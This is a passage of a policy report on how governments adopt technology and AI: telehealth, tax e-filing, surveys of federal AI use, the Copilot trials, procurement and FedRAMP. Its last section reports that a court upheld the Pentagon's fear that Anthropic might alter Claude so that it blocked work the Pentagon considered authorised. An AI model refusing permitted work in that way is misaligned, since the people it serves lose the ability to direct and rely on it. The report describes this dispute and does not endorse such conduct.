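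Between those months, the government let patients take telehealth calls at home, approved more services and practitioners, allowed consultations by ordinary telephone and relaxed its enforcement of privacy rules for video. Over all of 2020, 92% of patients who used telehealth did so from home, according to the American Hospital Association's *HHS reports 52.7 million Medicare telehealth visits during pandemic* (2021).

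Remote visits rose partly because of the new rules and partly because patients were afraid of waiting rooms. But the severity of local outbreaks explains little of the difference between cities. The share of visits held remotely reached 64% in Minneapolis and 60% in Detroit, although Detroit had about twelve times as many Covid hospitalisations per Medicare patient. In May, as doctors' surgeries reopened, the national share was still 30%.

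Doctors and patients already owned the equipment they needed for telemedicine, and the service was still a consultation. Earlier investment in electronic records probably helped too. Jiang and colleagues found that, in a survey from the first half of 2020, 82% of hospitals with basic electronic records offered telemedicine, compared with 28% of those without, though they did not adjust for hospital size or wealth.

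Telehealth kept some patients in contact with a doctor, especially for mental health. Its effect on the quality of care was less clear, and CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, called for more research in *New HHS Study Shows 63-Fold Increase in Medicare Telehealth Utilization* (2021).

### Filing taxes online

Brazil's tax authority launched internet filing in 1997. The share of personal income tax returns filed online rose from 25% in 1998 to 96% by 2003, according to Vasconcellos and Rua in *Impacts of Internet use on Public Administration*. They cite an estimate that a return cost $1.10 to process if handwritten, 40 cents if submitted on diskette and 13 cents if sent over the internet. The system cost about $300,000 to develop.

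The United States piloted electronic tax filing in 1986, eleven years before Brazil began. In the pilot, an employee had to plug a telephone into a modem for each transmission, according to the IRS (2011), the American tax authority. In 1998, about 20% of American individual returns were filed electronically (IRS Oversight Board, 2006), nearly the same share as in Brazil. The American share did not pass half until 2005. Congress had set a goal of 80% by 2007, but the share reached only about 57.5% (IRS Oversight Board, 2008).

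Brazilians had been able to prepare returns on the tax authority's own software since 1991, so online filing only saved them the trip to hand in a diskette. They could also file directly with the tax authority. The American system developed around paid tax preparers, some of whom suspected that electronic filing was a plot to gather material for audits, and filing did not become fully paperless until 2002. In 2006 electronic filing fell among people who prepared their own returns, partly because the IRS had closed its telephone filing service for simple returns, according to the Journal of Accountancy. In 2009 Congress required most preparers to file electronically, and by 2011 about three-quarters of individual returns were electronic.

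### Are public bodies slower than private ones?

American hospitals allow a partial comparison of public and private adoption, because public, non-profit and for-profit hospitals bought similar record systems in the same years. In the 2019 figures from Jiang and colleagues, 93% of non-profit hospitals had at least a basic system, compared with 73% of government hospitals and 60% of for-profit ones. For comprehensive systems, government and for-profit hospitals were almost equal, at 45% and 43%. Government hospitals were therefore slower than non-profit hospitals but no slower than for-profit ones.

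These percentages don't control for other differences between hospitals, such as size. Among hospitals with at least 400 beds, 95% had a basic system, compared with only 73% of those with fewer than 100. If government hospitals tend to be small, size could explain much of the gap between them and the non-profits.

*Adoption of Health Information Technologies by Area Socioeconomic Deprivation Among US Hospitals* examines why hospitals in poorer areas lag behind, taking into account characteristics including size, location, teaching status and ownership. Size accounted for the largest part of the telehealth gap that hospital characteristics could explain. Ownership, size and location all helped explain the gap in electronic exchange of records. The study was not designed to compare public with private hospitals, so it can't settle how they differ in adoption, but it suggests that a simple comparison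 of the two would be misleading.

There is too little evidence to say that public ownership itself slows adoption. Weak competition may well slow it, but for-profit hospitals, which should feel the most competitive pressure, were the slowest to adopt basic electronic records. Payments and rules had much clearer effects on adoption, and governments control both.

### What carries over to AI

A general-purpose AI model has more in common with the telephone in 2020 than with a hospital record system, because staff can open it in a browser on their existing computers, with nothing to install and no old records to convert. First use can therefore spread within weeks, sometimes without the employer's permission. David's account of factories still applies after that. An agency whose caseworkers draft the same letters with a chatbot, for the same three people to approve, is like a factory that replaced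 its steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else.

AI also creates checking work that online tax filing did not. Software can check whether a tax return arrived intact and whether its sums add up. But if an AI summary of a patient's history leaves out an allergy, somebody may have to read the whole history to notice, which can use up the time the summary saved.

AI also changes faster than earlier technologies did. A factory owner who rebuilt around electric motors in 1920 could expect the new layout to last for decades. AI models improve within months, so a ten-year contract for a fixed list of functions would be an even worse idea now than it was in 2003. But current models can write and adapt software, which might make the tailoring that delayed the English programme much cheaper, though it would not have made more trusts want the product.

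The lesson of HITECH applies to AI almost unchanged. If a government pays hospitals to install AI, they will probably install it but have little reason to change how they work. Paying for shorter waits or fewer missed diagnoses would be harder to administer, but it would give them that reason.

Some AI tools also depend on the earlier technology. A model that summarises patients' histories can read only the records held on computer, and 145 of the 184 English trusts that answered the BMJ still write at least some of their notes on paper.

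## How much AI do public bodies use, and what have they gained?

American federal agencies have had to list the ways they use AI since a 2020 executive order. In 2025, 41 agencies together reported more than 3,600 uses, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). That is 69% more than in 2024 and about five times the 2023 total of a little over 700.

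Among the projects for which agencies gave a stage, nearly 60% were pilots or at an earlier stage. If the other projects were similar, about 1,500 of the 3,600 were in operation.

### What the federal lists count

Each entry is a "use case", meaning one purpose for which an agency uses AI or plans to. A chatbot available to every employee counts once, and so does a model used by three analysts, so the count is a poor measure of scale. The Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits to tens of millions of people, listed about 33 use cases. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs its own hospitals, listed about 370. These counts don't show whether pensioners or veterans benefit more from AI.

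Five large agencies supplied over half of all entries in each of the three years. Brookings suggests that smaller agencies may have less capacity to experiment, which is plausible, but large agencies also have more work to use AI on. In 2025, agencies with at least 15,000 employees averaged 211 entries, and those with fewer than 1,000 averaged five. At those averages, an agency of 500 people would have more entries per employee than one of 60,000.

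The growth is real, but better reporting accounts for part of it. The White House budget office clarified its instructions in 2024 and 2025, so agencies probably listed some tools they had left out before. Entries are also hard to track from year to year, because some agencies give them no permanent identifier. Brookings matched just over 1,000 entries between 2024 and 2025 by agency and name, about half of the 2024 list. The rest may have ended or only changed names, so it is hard to tell how many pilots become routine.

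Agencies report their own AI uses, and some offices are unsure what to include. For most high-impact tools already in use, agencies left out some of the required information about safeguards. Their lists omit anything they cannot disclose and the AI projects of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. The lists cover only official projects, so they exclude uses such as an analyst pasting a report into a personal chatbot account.

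Similarly, nearly every American state has launched an AI pilot, but only a few have integrated AI widely, according to Government Technology. In its *Government AI Landscape Assessment* (2026), the non-profit Code for America found that states were moving quickly on governance and experiments but more slowly on wider use, and were not yet measuring AI's effects systematically.

### Does government lag behind private employers?

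Surveys count people instead of projects. The polling company Gallup asked American employees in late 2025 how often they used AI at work. These are the results from Makridis, in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*:

| | Public sector | Private sector |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI at least a few times a year | 43% | 41% |
| Use AI daily or several times a week | 21% | 25% |
| Say their organisation has a clear AI strategy | 37% | 53% |
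| Use AI frequently, where the employer has adopted it and managers support it | 65% | 80% |
| Use AI frequently, where the employer has adopted it but managers give little support | 37% | 44% |

Public employees were slightly more likely than private employees to have used AI at all, but slightly less likely to use it often. This comparison favors the public sector because more of its employees work at desks, where AI is most useful. In finance, 40% of employees used AI frequently, compared with 19% in retail. If Gallup compared government clerks only with private clerks, the gap in frequent use would probably be wider than four points. The last two rows of the table offer some support for this, because private employers that have adopted AI are probably more often offices than shops.

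Public employees have taken up AI quickly. The share using it at least a few times a year rose from 17% in mid-2023 to 28% in mid-2024. Private-sector use has grown too. By February 2026, 28% of all American employees used AI at least a few times a week, according to Gallup.

Figures from InnovateUS, a non-profit that trains public employees, seem much less encouraging. Nearly two-thirds of its trainees had never used generative AI at work, according to McCue's (2026) article about a report that the researcher Gregory Porumbescu co-wrote. Of 106,300 people who answered a survey before their course, 51% had never used generative AI and another 14% had used it only outside work (Blake 2026, *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports*).

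Timing explains most of the disagreement between InnovateUS and Gallup. InnovateUS collected its answers between June 2024 and May 2026. In Gallup's polls, the share of public employees who did not use AI at work fell from 72% in mid-2024 to 57% in late 2025, and the InnovateUS figure of 65% lies between the two. The comparison is rough because Gallup asked about AI in general, and people who sign up for an introductory course may know less about it than their colleagues. InnovateUS also has no private-sector comparison group, so its figures can't show whether government lags.

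Surveys can also overstate use, because people who like a tool are more willing to answer questions about it. GSA, which manages the American government's buildings and much of its purchasing, could check this against computer logs. About 35% of its employees tried its in-house chatbot during the first five weeks, in spring 2025, but 74% of the 281 employees who answered the agency's survey had used it. Daily users made up 2% of the staff and 14% of the respondents.

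The logs also show that much of the use was light, with the median user entering six prompts in five weeks. But the logs cover only one tool. Of the 72 respondents who had never opened the in-house chatbot, 39 were using a different AI tool.

### Individual use and official adoption in ten countries

Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026), in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, surveyed 3,362 public employees in March 2025. They asked people about their own use and whether their organisation had adopted AI:

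| | Have used generative AI at work | Say their organisation has adopted AI |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 84% | Just over 50% |
| United States | 70% | 32% |
| Seven EU countries | 65% | 19% |
| United Kingdom | 55% | 36% |

The figures in the first column are almost certainly too high for public employees as a whole. The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays its members to answer surveys, and those members are likely to be comfortable with new software. Their American figure is 70% for generative AI alone, while Gallup found 43% for any AI several months later. The ranking of countries isn't reliable either, because younger people use AI more, and 52% of the South African respondents were under 30, compared with 12% of the British ones.

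The gap between the two columns is better evidence, because the same people answered both questions. Some may not know what their organisation has adopted, but that is unlikely to explain the EU's 46-point gap. An employee can open a chatbot much more easily than a ministry can buy one. ITIF's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026) describes a similar contrast in a Google-sponsored survey of ten countries, in which only 18% of public employees thought governments were using AI effectively.

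Most of this use is office work. In the survey by Esnaashari and colleagues, more than 70% of generative AI users wrote emails with it, and over half used it to read and edit documents. Working directly with the public was the least common use in every profession.

The office AI used in British government is usually Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. *Using it, not trusting it* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that in a survey of 130 Scottish public employees, 94 of the 98 who used approved AI tools used Copilot. Copilot is also the tool the British government has tested most widely.

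### The 26-minute figure

Between October and December 2024, twelve British government organisations gave Copilot to 20,000 employees. Near the end of the trial, users estimated how much time it saved them each day, choosing from ranges between "none or less than 5 minutes" and "more than an hour". The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year, based on the midpoint of each range and counting the top one as 60 minutes.

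The users liked the tool, and 82% did not want to go back to working without it. The time saving is less certain because nobody timed the work and there was no comparison group. People find it hard to estimate how long a task would have taken without the tool, especially when they hope to keep it.

The people who answered were also unusually keen users. Only 7,115 of the 20,000 licence holders replied, and 2% of them had never used Copilot, whereas about a fifth of all licence holders did not use it in a typical month. If everyone who didn't reply saved no time, the average across all 20,000 would be as low as about 9 minutes a day. The true average is probably between that and the average respondents reported, assuming they estimated their own savings correctly.

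Pennsylvania trained 175 state employees to use ChatGPT, and they reported saving an average of 95 minutes on days when they used it, according to Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability*. At that rate, an employee who used ChatGPT one day a week would save an average of 19 minutes per workday.

### A closer look at one department

The Department for Business and Trade was one of the twelve organisations in the British trial, and it studied its own 1,000 licences in more detail. It gave about 70% of them to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen employees. It then asked licence holders to keep a diary for a week in November 2024, recording each task they did with Copilot, how long it took, and how long it would have taken without it.

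The analysts counted time as a loss if an employee threw away Copilot's output or did a task only because Copilot was available, a sensible correction that the larger survey lacked. After this correction, Copilot still saved a little time on most kinds of task, with the largest savings in written work. Scheduling meetings and generating images took longer with Copilot.

In *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), the department found no evidence that the time savings led to higher productivity. Colleagues without a licence had not noticed any improvement in those who had one.

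This does not show that productivity stayed the same. The department interviewed only six people without licences and did not compare the output of teams with and without Copilot. Even a real saving of 26 minutes a day would be about 6% of working time, which colleagues could easily miss. The diaries, by contrast, are biased towards finding a benefit, because volunteers wrote 82% of the 300 that the department analysed.

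Microsoft's usage records are better evidence than the interviews. Licence holders averaged 1.14 Copilot actions per working day. At that rate, each action would have to save about 23 minutes for the daily saving to reach 26 minutes. Using Copilot to draft a long report might save that much, but using it to reword an email would not. A small group of heavy users may well have saved half an hour a day, but the average licence holder in this department probably saved far less.

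### A randomised trial at a central bank

*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) describes a more rigorous but much smaller trial of AI on public employees, run by the Central Bank of Ireland. The researchers recruited 143 of the bank's staff and let each choose between answering questions about an insurance company's financial report and analysing a large insurance dataset. Everyone first took a test without AI. The researchers then randomly gave some of them a tool built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and graded the answers without knowing who had used it.

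People who had AI to help with the documents finished in 33 minutes on average, compared with 50 minutes for those without it, and their answers scored 17% higher. Staff who had done badly on the first test gained the most. The tool did well on questions whose answers were in one part of the report and worse on those that required gathering information from all over it.

AI made the work with data worse. The group using it scored 32.3 out of 40, 12% lower than the 36.5 scored by the group without it. The groups did not differ significantly in how long they took. People without AI had a spreadsheet with ready-made summary tables, which is hard to improve on for looking up exact numbers.

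Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a satisfaction survey, although participants still timed themselves. The main limitation is that it was a test, so nobody at the central bank had to get a manager to approve an answer or defend it to an insurance company. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that randomised trials of AI at work often lack realism because researchers run them in artificial settings. The bank's trial measured time and quality on single tasks, but could not measure whether the bank supervised insurers any better.

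### Why saved minutes may not reach the public

The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) reports that AI has not yet produced the substantial financial savings promised, in government or in business. It gives two main reasons. First, speeding up one step does not speed up the whole process when the work still has to wait for approval or human judgement, as in the 100-day decision described earlier. Second, a few minutes saved here and there rarely add up to a useful block of time.

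Suppose 100 people in a benefits office each save 26 minutes a day. Together they save about 43 hours a day, nearly the working time of six people. To turn that time into financial savings, the office would have to leave six posts empty and share their work among the other 94 people. That is possible, but a manager would have to reorganise the office, and the six jobs may need skills that the remaining staff lack.

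Turning the minutes saved into faster decisions is even harder when work is waiting on a few people. Suppose ten of the 100 sign off all the claims and have a backlog. The other 90 save 39 hours a day between them, but this doesn't shorten claimants' wait. The ten save about four hours, which lets them sign off at most 6% more claims. The backlog grows if the other 90 use the time they save to send more files for signature.

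Past experience is also a reason to doubt such a large gain. Esnaashari and colleagues note that productivity in British public services grew by only 0.2% a year between 1997 and 2019. A 6% increase would equal about thirty years of growth at that rate. AI may be much more useful than earlier software, but it would have to be extraordinarily useful for every minute reported as saved to become extra output.

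The auditors' guide is advice for committees that oversee public bodies, and it does not cite the studies behind its claim about savings, but other evidence is consistent with that claim. In a McKinsey survey that Blake cites, 80% of private-sector employees said AI improved their productivity, but only 37% reported a positive effect on their organisation's earnings. A likely explanation, quoted in *Gallup Half of Employed American Adults Now Use AI on the Job* (McGraw, 2026), is that many organisations have not redesigned their work around AI. Factory owners made the same mistake when they did not redesign their work around electric motors.

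Even with figures for a whole office, it can be hard to tell what effect AI had. The internal control office of a Brazilian health department took an average of 17.9 days to process a case in 2023 and 14.7 days in 2024, when it used AI, a fall of 18%. But the office also processed 9.8% fewer cases, according to *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026). The average time would probably have fallen without AI if fewer cases arrived, and the backlog grew if just as many arrived as before.

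The same office's largest gains were in particular kinds of case. The time to enforce a decision fell from 17.8 days to less than one. The average time for all cases fell by only 18%, so either these cases were a small part of the work or other kinds barely improved.

### Where the time goes

Saved time that doesn't increase output may go into better work, shorter hours or a less tiring day. In the ten-country survey, 67% of generative AI users said it freed time for more creative or enjoyable work. The Department for Business and Trade found that neurodivergent employees were more satisfied with Copilot than their colleagues were, and one with dyslexia said they could confidently take on a wider range of tasks. Employees benefit from these changes, and the public does too if, for example, experienced staff stay longer or make fewer mistakes.

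Esnaashari and colleagues also found that about 80% of users felt more productive, but only 29% said that AI had increased what their employer expected of them. That share was below 20% in Britain, the United States and the EU, and more than half in South Africa. Esnaashari's team suggests the 29% figure could mean that AI has not yet changed much, or it could be an early sign that employers will absorb the saved time by demanding more. Higher demands are bad for an overworked nurse or teacher, but an employer who expects nothing more after staff save time is also unlikely to deliver more to the public.

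Public bodies may spend some of the time they save handling extra demand created by other people's use of AI. An office that saves 26 minutes per employee could still fall behind if its workload grows faster. The National Audit Office warns that automated tools can produce surges of applications and complaints, including legitimate ones from people who previously found the forms too difficult. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) sets out criteria for collecting cases in which citizens' use of AI increases demand on a public service.

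### Would newer tools do better?

In these trials, the British government and the Irish central bank tested tools from 2024, and the best models have improved greatly since then. Current models are much better at calculation and at gathering facts from long documents, both of which GPT-4o handled badly in the Irish trial, so that trial's result for data analysis is a poor guide to what a central bank could expect now.

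In 2024, Copilot mostly produced drafts or summaries when employees asked for them. Newer AI agents can carry out a series of steps by themselves, such as opening an application, checking each document against a database and filling in the case record. An agent that handles a whole file can save an employee an uninterrupted hour rather than scattered minutes. The savings also depend less on whether each employee remembers to use the tool.

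Maryland has contracted with Anthropic for an assistant that will help residents apply for benefits such as food aid and Medicaid, and will help caseworkers verify documents and check eligibility. Caseworkers process more than 150,000 documents by hand each month, according to *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026). If each takes five minutes, that is 12,500 hours a month, or the work of about 80 full-time employees. Applicants may be waiting for their documents to be processed, so saving time on this step is more likely to benefit them than saving time on emails.

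This is a good argument against using the 2024 trials to set a ceiling on what AI can do for public bodies, but it doesn't show that those bodies have already gained more. A claim that an agent prepares in seconds still has to wait if the law requires a caseworker to sign it. Better models also do little for the many employees who have access to AI but hardly use it. The same Brookings analysis warns that better systems may overtake a pilot before an agency can expand it. Code for America expects states that want agents to repeat much of the preparation and experimentation they did for generative AI.

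The evidence also arrives late. The British government published its Copilot results in June 2025, six months after the trial ended. Esnaashari and colleagues published their survey results in November 2026, twenty months after the survey. Any gains from the agents of 2026 may not appear in careful studies until 2027 or 2028, so the shortage of proof today is only weak evidence that the gains don't exist.

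Maryland could get an answer sooner by giving the assistant to some offices a few months before others. It would need to record how long applicants wait and how often caseworkers make the wrong decision, starting before the first office gets the assistant. If waiting times fell only in the offices with the assistant, and errors did not rise, the state would have measured a benefit to the public, which surveys of minutes saved cannot do.

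## How do procurement, budgets and security approval slow adoption?

Suppose an American benefits agency wants to use its ordinary budget to pay for an AI assistant that answers claimants' questions and checks their forms. According to Brookings, federal agencies begin preparing a budget a year and a half before the fiscal year starts. To get the money on 1 October 2027, the agency had to start in about April 2026, when most of the models it will be able to buy did not yet exist.

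The long lead time lets the White House and Congress weigh each request against other uses of the money. But Congress often finishes late, and agencies usually cannot start new projects on the stopgap funding it passes in the meantime.

### The contract

The agency then has to buy the assistant under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main rulebook for purchases. The agency normally describes what it needs, invites offers and judges them by criteria it announced in advance. These rules are meant to keep purchases fair and open and to get good value. Without them, an official could pick a friend's company or whichever supplier gave the most impressive demonstration.

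The FAR works less well for services that agencies pay for as they use them. Agencies usually get frontier models through cloud services, meaning computing and software they reach over a network, and suppliers generally charge for these by use. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, interviewed officials at 24 large agencies for *Cloud Computing* (2026), and 15 agencies reported that outdated parts of the FAR made cloud services harder to buy. Officials said none of the standard contract types suited charging by use. Even within GSA, which helps other agencies buy goods and services, offices disagreed about whether the rules allowed one common type of contract.

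The government rewrote all 53 parts of the Federal Acquisition Regulation between April and October 2025. The new version does not define cloud computing, and its definition of information technology dates from 2004. A companion guide describes a contract that fixes the price per unit of use and leaves the quantity open, which seems a good fit for AI models. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) considers it too early to tell whether this guidance will be enough. The old definitions come from statutes, so GAO suggested that Congress change them.

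### Two security approvals

Claimants' files contain private information, so the agency also has to verify that the assistant is secure. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) was set up to reduce this work by giving cloud services a security approval that other agencies can reuse, so that each agency doesn't have to repeat the full assessment.

Many suppliers never get FedRAMP approval. Officials at 11 agencies told GAO that they had failed to buy a service, or had bought it much later than planned, because the supplier could not or would not go through FedRAMP. Two small suppliers had spent between $367,000 and $3 million on updating their systems for it. The housing department began a purchase from an approved supplier, but had to start again when the supplier gave up its approval because keeping it cost too much. According to GAO, FedRAMP has approved less than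 1% of the cloud services on the commercial market.

ITIF's *Reforming FedRAMP* reported that in 2020 the central board aimed to finish each review within six months but had the staff to take on only about three suppliers a quarter. A supplier could therefore wait a long time before its review began.

A slow security review can still leave important questions unanswered. Dudley and Burke (2026), in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"*, report that FedRAMP approved one of Microsoft's largest cloud products even though government reviewers could not vouch for its security. Microsoft had failed for years to explain fully how it protected sensitive information moving between its servers.

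After a service is authorized through FedRAMP, the agency still has to issue its own authority to operate, a senior official's decision to accept the risk of running a system. This separate decision is needed because the risk depends on how the agency will use the service, which FedRAMP reviewers cannot know. A chatbot carries much less risk when it drafts press releases than when it reads claimants' medical records.

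Frequent updates complicate security approval. Brookings notes that an authority to operate rests on a security assessment at a single point in time, and that major changes typically trigger another one. In February 2026, FedRAMP began letting cloud services notify the government of significant changes instead of requesting approval, but an agency may still want to test each new model on its own cases. It probably should, because a model that is better on average can be worse at handling a particular form.

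### Asking claimants what they think

If the agency wants to survey claimants about the assistant, it may also need approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. The act protects people from needless government forms by requiring public notice and comment, followed by a decision from the White House budget office. Brookings puts the wait at six to nine months.

The agency could launch the assistant without a survey, but to find out whether claimants' experience improved, it needs to survey them both before and after the launch. It therefore has to write the questions and apply for approval long before anyone has used the assistant.

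### How long the whole purchase takes

The time needed for contracting and for agency security decisions varies too much to give one typical figure for either, so the table assumes six months for contracting and three months for the security decision. The other times come from the sources above.

| Step | What it protects | Time | When it can happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget request | Control of public spending | 18 months | First, unless the agency already has money |
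| Contract | Fair competition, value for money | 6 months (assumed) | Mostly after the money arrives |
| FedRAMP approval | Security | 6 months (target in 2020) | During the budget stage or earlier |
| Authority to operate | Security and privacy in the agency's own use | 3 months (assumed) | After the agency chooses a supplier |
| Paperwork Reduction Act approval | The public's time | 6 to 9 months | Alongside the contract and authority to operate |

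These steps would take up to 42 months if done one after another. If the supplier gets through FedRAMP during the budget stage, and the survey approval runs alongside the contract and the agency's security decision, the total falls to 27 months. An agency that already had the money and chose an approved product could finish in nine months.

Many models come out in that time. In the 18 months before the 2026 fiscal year began, OpenAI released GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4, and Google released Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5. That makes ten major releases, not counting smaller and cheaper versions. At the same rate, about 15 would come out during a 27-month purchase and 23 during a 42-month one.

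The agency can avoid ending up 15 models behind, though, because it requests money for a purpose and can choose the model much later. In the 27-month case, if it chose the model when the money arrived, it would be only nine months behind, or about five releases. It could avoid most of that gap if the contract let the supplier replace the model after a short test. Claimants would still wait 27 months for any assistant, and a better contract would not shorten the first 18.

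### Britain and the European Union

The Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025, gave British public bodies more freedom to design their own competitions. A National Audit Office report published a month earlier, on how the government deals with technology suppliers, suggests that many of the problems with technology purchases start before any competition. According to Sanchez-Graells's summary in *Learning digital procurement's hard lessons before jumping in*, departments awarded digital contracts with too little preparation and did not make full use of their own technical experts. The auditors recommended that departments work out their main requirements before inviting bids.

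Sanchez-Graells, a legal scholar who studies public procurement, concludes that the British government should slow down. He argues that buying AI faster with too few skilled buyers would lock departments into problems that become impossible or extremely expensive to fix. The National Programme for IT supports this argument, because its ten-year contracts were for software that too few hospitals wanted.

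A department can spend a year on legal review and still not know what it needs. Preparation helps only if it includes talking to staff, testing products and looking at the data. Sanchez-Graells wants the government to invest in skills, data and processes, with temporary regulation and independent oversight in the meantime. That is a stronger proposal than delay alone, but departments would still go without useful tools for longer.

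European Union law usually requires a public body to allow at least 40 days in total when it runs an open competition for a large contract. Under the 2014 procurement directive, suppliers must usually get at least 30 days to submit electronic bids. The public body must then normally wait at least ten days between announcing the winner and signing, so that losing bidders can challenge the decision. If a purchase takes a year, most of that time has gone on other things, such as writing the requirements, comparing bids and getting internal approval. A legal challenge can add much more time, but most of the delay is probably within the buyer's control. The same may be true of the months-long contracting delays in the NHS chest-scan programme.

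### FedRAMP 20x

The American government has tried several remedies, the most ambitious of which is FedRAMP 20x, announced in March 2025. Under 20x, suppliers provide measurable evidence of their security instead of describing it in long documents, and they no longer need an agency to sponsor them. The goal is for software to check at least 80% of the requirements.

According to FedRAMP's *Timeline*, the programme initially approved 12 of 26 submissions in the first pilot and 8 of 14 in the second. It also approved 144 services in the 2025 fiscal year and cleared its backlog. The new process, 20x, can't explain much of that improvement, because it had produced only its first dozen approvals by then. Most of the 144 must have come through the older process.

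FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced in June that 20x was no longer just a pilot. Applications for Class C, the level for common business services, opened on 31 August, according to Schellman (2026), a company that assesses suppliers. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that the AI company Perplexity became the first to earn a full Class C certification about nine weeks later. That is much faster than the old six-month target, but Perplexity was the fastest applicant and could have prepared its evidence before August, so its time may not be typical. Nearly 100 products had begun the process by November, and their times will be a better guide to how long certification usually takes.

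The reform itself was slow, with the first certification under the full 20x rules coming more than 17 months after the announcement, nearly as long as the budget cycle. FedRAMP also says that agencies already widely use products from the pilots, including ChatGPT, but admits that it lacks the data to show this. So far, there is evidence that 20x speeds up approval, but little that it speeds up adoption.

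Some fixes are simpler. Agencies had complained to GAO that they couldn't tell which of a large supplier's services were approved. In November 2026 FedRAMP began listing each certified service on the product's public page.

### Shared prices and a shared platform

GSA's OneGov programme negotiates prices for the whole government, so that agencies do not each have to bargain with the same supplier. Agencies' prices for identical software had routinely varied by up to 20%, according to the budget office. By August 2026, the programme's reported savings exceeded $1.6 billion (Robles, 2026, *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI*).

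Lower prices may well encourage agencies to buy, but savings figures do not show that agencies bought sooner or served anyone better. Some of the prices were also introductory. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies a year of access to their chatbots for $1. An agency whose staff have built their routines around a chatbot during that year will find it hard to refuse a higher price. By August 2026, GSA had agreed to extend some OneGov deals, which postpones the problem.

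GSA also runs USAi, a shared platform where agencies can try AI models. Brookings credits USAi and FedRAMP 20x with reducing barriers to authorisation but gives no figures for the time saved. GSA could measure the time saved by USAi fairly easily by comparing how long agencies wait between asking for a model and first using it, with and without the platform.

### The Technology Modernization Fund

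The Technology Modernization Fund gives agencies money for technology projects outside the normal budget cycle. In July 2026 the fund asked for AI and permitting proposals by 24 July (Edwards, 2026, *TMF Seeks Proposals for Federal AI, Permitting Modernization Projects*). On 2 October, *New TMF investments* (Will, 2026) reported four awards for AI and permitting worth $83 million. These probably came from the July call. If so, agencies got an answer ten weeks after the deadline, compared with 18 months for an ordinary budget request.

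However, the fund's $83 million is only about 0.06% of the roughly $140 billion the government planned to spend on information technology in the 2025 fiscal year. Applicants also have to write extensive documentation and multiyear implementation plans, which partly defeats the fund's purpose when the technology changes within months.

Agencies are generally expected to repay the money from future savings or later budgets. This suits a project that cuts a known bill by closing an expensive data centre, but it suits AI badly if the gain is 26 minutes a day spread over thousands of employees, or a shorter wait for claimants, because neither gives the agency cash to make repayments. Brookings found that uncertainty about repayment and future budgets may discourage agency leaders from applying, or from asking for as much as a project needs. The repayment rule protects taxpayers from projects that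 never deliver their promised savings, but it also makes the fund less suited to projects that mainly benefit the public.

Congress also has to keep renewing the fund. Its authority lapsed for two months before Congress renewed it until September 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Pass S.3306/H.R.2985*. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a stopgap bill that month included another extension. An agency planning a three-year project cannot be sure the fund will exist when it needs a second payment.

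### Dependence on suppliers

Contractors helped build 72% of the AI projects that federal agencies have deployed, counting only those whose developer the agencies identified. Agencies built the other 28% alone. Among projects not yet deployed, in-house work and contracting were about equally common. Brookings suggests that agencies may have become better at building their own tools, so newer projects rely less on contractors, or that they may be able to build a prototype but need a company to turn it into a working service. The figures don't show which explanation is right, and agencies did not identify the developer for more than half of all entries in the 2025 lists.

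Relying on a contractor is often sensible, since hardly any agency could build a frontier model. But the supplier may raise its price, drop the product or get into a dispute with the government after the agency has reorganised its work around the product. Using several suppliers can reduce this risk, but 11 of the 24 agencies told GAO that it created new technical difficulties. Labor Department officials said that even when parts of a system could move between clouds, the underlying technology usually belonged to one company.

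### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude to kill autonomously in war or to spy on Americans on a large scale. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.

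Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) gives a timeline based on the court's opinion. On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms, and the company refused on the 26th. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. According to Croxton's *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026), the government more typically gives this label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments. Brookings says Anthropic is the first American company to receive it.

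Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, partly because the Pentagon used two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, which let the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar it from defence work. The majority held that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to prevent it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

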